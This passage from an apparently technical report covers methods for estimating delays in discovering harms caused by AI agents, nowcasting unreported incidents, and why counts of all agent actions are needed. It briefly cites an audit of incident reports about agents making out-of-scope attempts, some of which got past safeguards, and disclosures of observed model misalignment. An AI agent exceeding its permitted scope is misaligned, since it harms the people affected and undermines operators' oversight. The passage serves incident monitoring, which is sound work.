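In the example with 850 records, only the harms from January to May are old enough to have been discovered after a seven-month delay. The database has 500 of them, and 250 took seven months to discover. The estimated share with the short delay is 1 − 250/500 = 50%, which is correct.

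Reverse-time estimation fails on the six-month database because no harm in it is old enough to show a seven-month delay. The resulting estimate is that 100% of harms surface within two weeks. The method recovers the pattern of delays only up to the longest delay the database could contain, and the share of harms with longer delays remains unknown.

Bouke's audit covers 22 incident reports, few enough to work through by hand. It gives the month of the event and the month of disclosure for 19 of them, and its search ended in September 2026. The uncorrected median delay from event to disclosure is three months.

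| Delay in months | Incidents with this delay | Incidents in the comparison | Share disclosed by then, uncorrected | Share disclosed by then, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 89% | 56% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 84% | 47% |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 68% | 35% |

The correction raises the median from three months to five, among delays of up to 11 months, and halves the share disclosed within three months. These figures are fragile because the two longest delays are single incidents, each compared with only three others. Two of the 19 incidents were deliberate experiments with no effect outside the test, and only one of the 22 happened in ordinary deployment. The dates are those of disclosure, which may come long after discovery.

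Even with a larger sample, the method would still assume that harms from different months have the same pattern of delays. But eight of the 19 disclosures came in September 2026, when OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. When a company releases several old cases at once, their delays reflect when it decided to publish. If companies now disclose incidents sooner, five months is too long an estimate for future cases.

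### Estimating the harms not yet reported

*Nowcasting* uses the pattern of delays to estimate how many recent harms are not yet in the records. The simplest version divides each month's count by the share of that month's reports expected to have arrived by now. The database of 850 records has 50 harms for each month from June to December, and half of the reports for those months should have arrived. The estimate is therefore 50/0.5 = 100 harms a month, and the apparent improvement in June disappears.

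Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, track AI incidents with methods that epidemiologists use to follow outbreaks while test results are still coming in. They correct the incident counts for reporting delays, divide by a measure of how much people use the technology, and try to allow for media attention. One of their two case studies covers 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days.

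Such a long delay makes recent estimates very uncertain. If incidents were reported at a constant rate with that mean delay, an incident from 30 days ago would have a 16% chance of being in the database, so each recorded incident of that age would represent about six. Dividing the number of reports by that chance would still give an estimate of zero for a month with no reports, and 57% of the months in the vehicle data had no incidents.

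Nowcasting also can't add harms that nobody will ever report, so an operator would still need an audit to find those.

Abraham and colleagues compared the media-based incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. They concluded that statistical models of this kind are inadequate on their own for determining risk. They recommend using the corrected data to help expert panels judge which stage a type of harm has reached, from no known cases through rapid growth to routine occurrence or effective control. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, but an operator can't use it to decide how many people a complaints desk needs.

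### No count of actions

Estimating the risk per action requires a count of all actions, including the ones that did no harm. Suppose a database has 30 reports about one agent and 10 about another. If the first agent carried out 3 million actions and the second 100,000, the rates are 10 and 100 reports per million actions, so the agent with fewer reports has the higher rate.

Self-driving cars are unusual because California publishes the number of miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate deepfake use from the popularity of open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. For agents, an equivalent of miles driven would be a monthly count of executed actions by type and version, which only developers and operators can supply.

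Bouke found that incident reports gave neither the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one nor the number that safeguards blocked. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing databases depend on voluntary, public information and usually leave out sensitive records. They recommend that developers keep agents' activity logs and make them available to investigators. A log of one incident could help date the action exactly, but it would not show how many similar actions went well.

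Reverse-time estimation also can't show how often an agent's actions lead to discovered harm. In the Aalen–Johansen estimates for the 1,000 invented actions, 23% of the harms discovered within 90 days are discovered by day 10 and 55% by day 40. Dated reports could, at best, reveal these percentages, which would be the same for an agent with harm discovered within 90 days for 0.85% of its actions instead of 8.5%.

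Public reports also leave out most rollbacks and account closures, which affect the delays. Under safeguards A and B, described earlier, people discovered harm at the same rate among open actions, but staff rolled actions back ten times as fast under B. If those rates continued indefinitely, the median delay among discovered harms would be about 17 months under A and three months under B. Discoveries under B come early because few actions stay open long enough to be discovered late. An operator that used B's delays for an agent without a rollback system would expect nearly all discoveries to come much sooner than they would, and might stop looking while most of the harm was still undiscovered.
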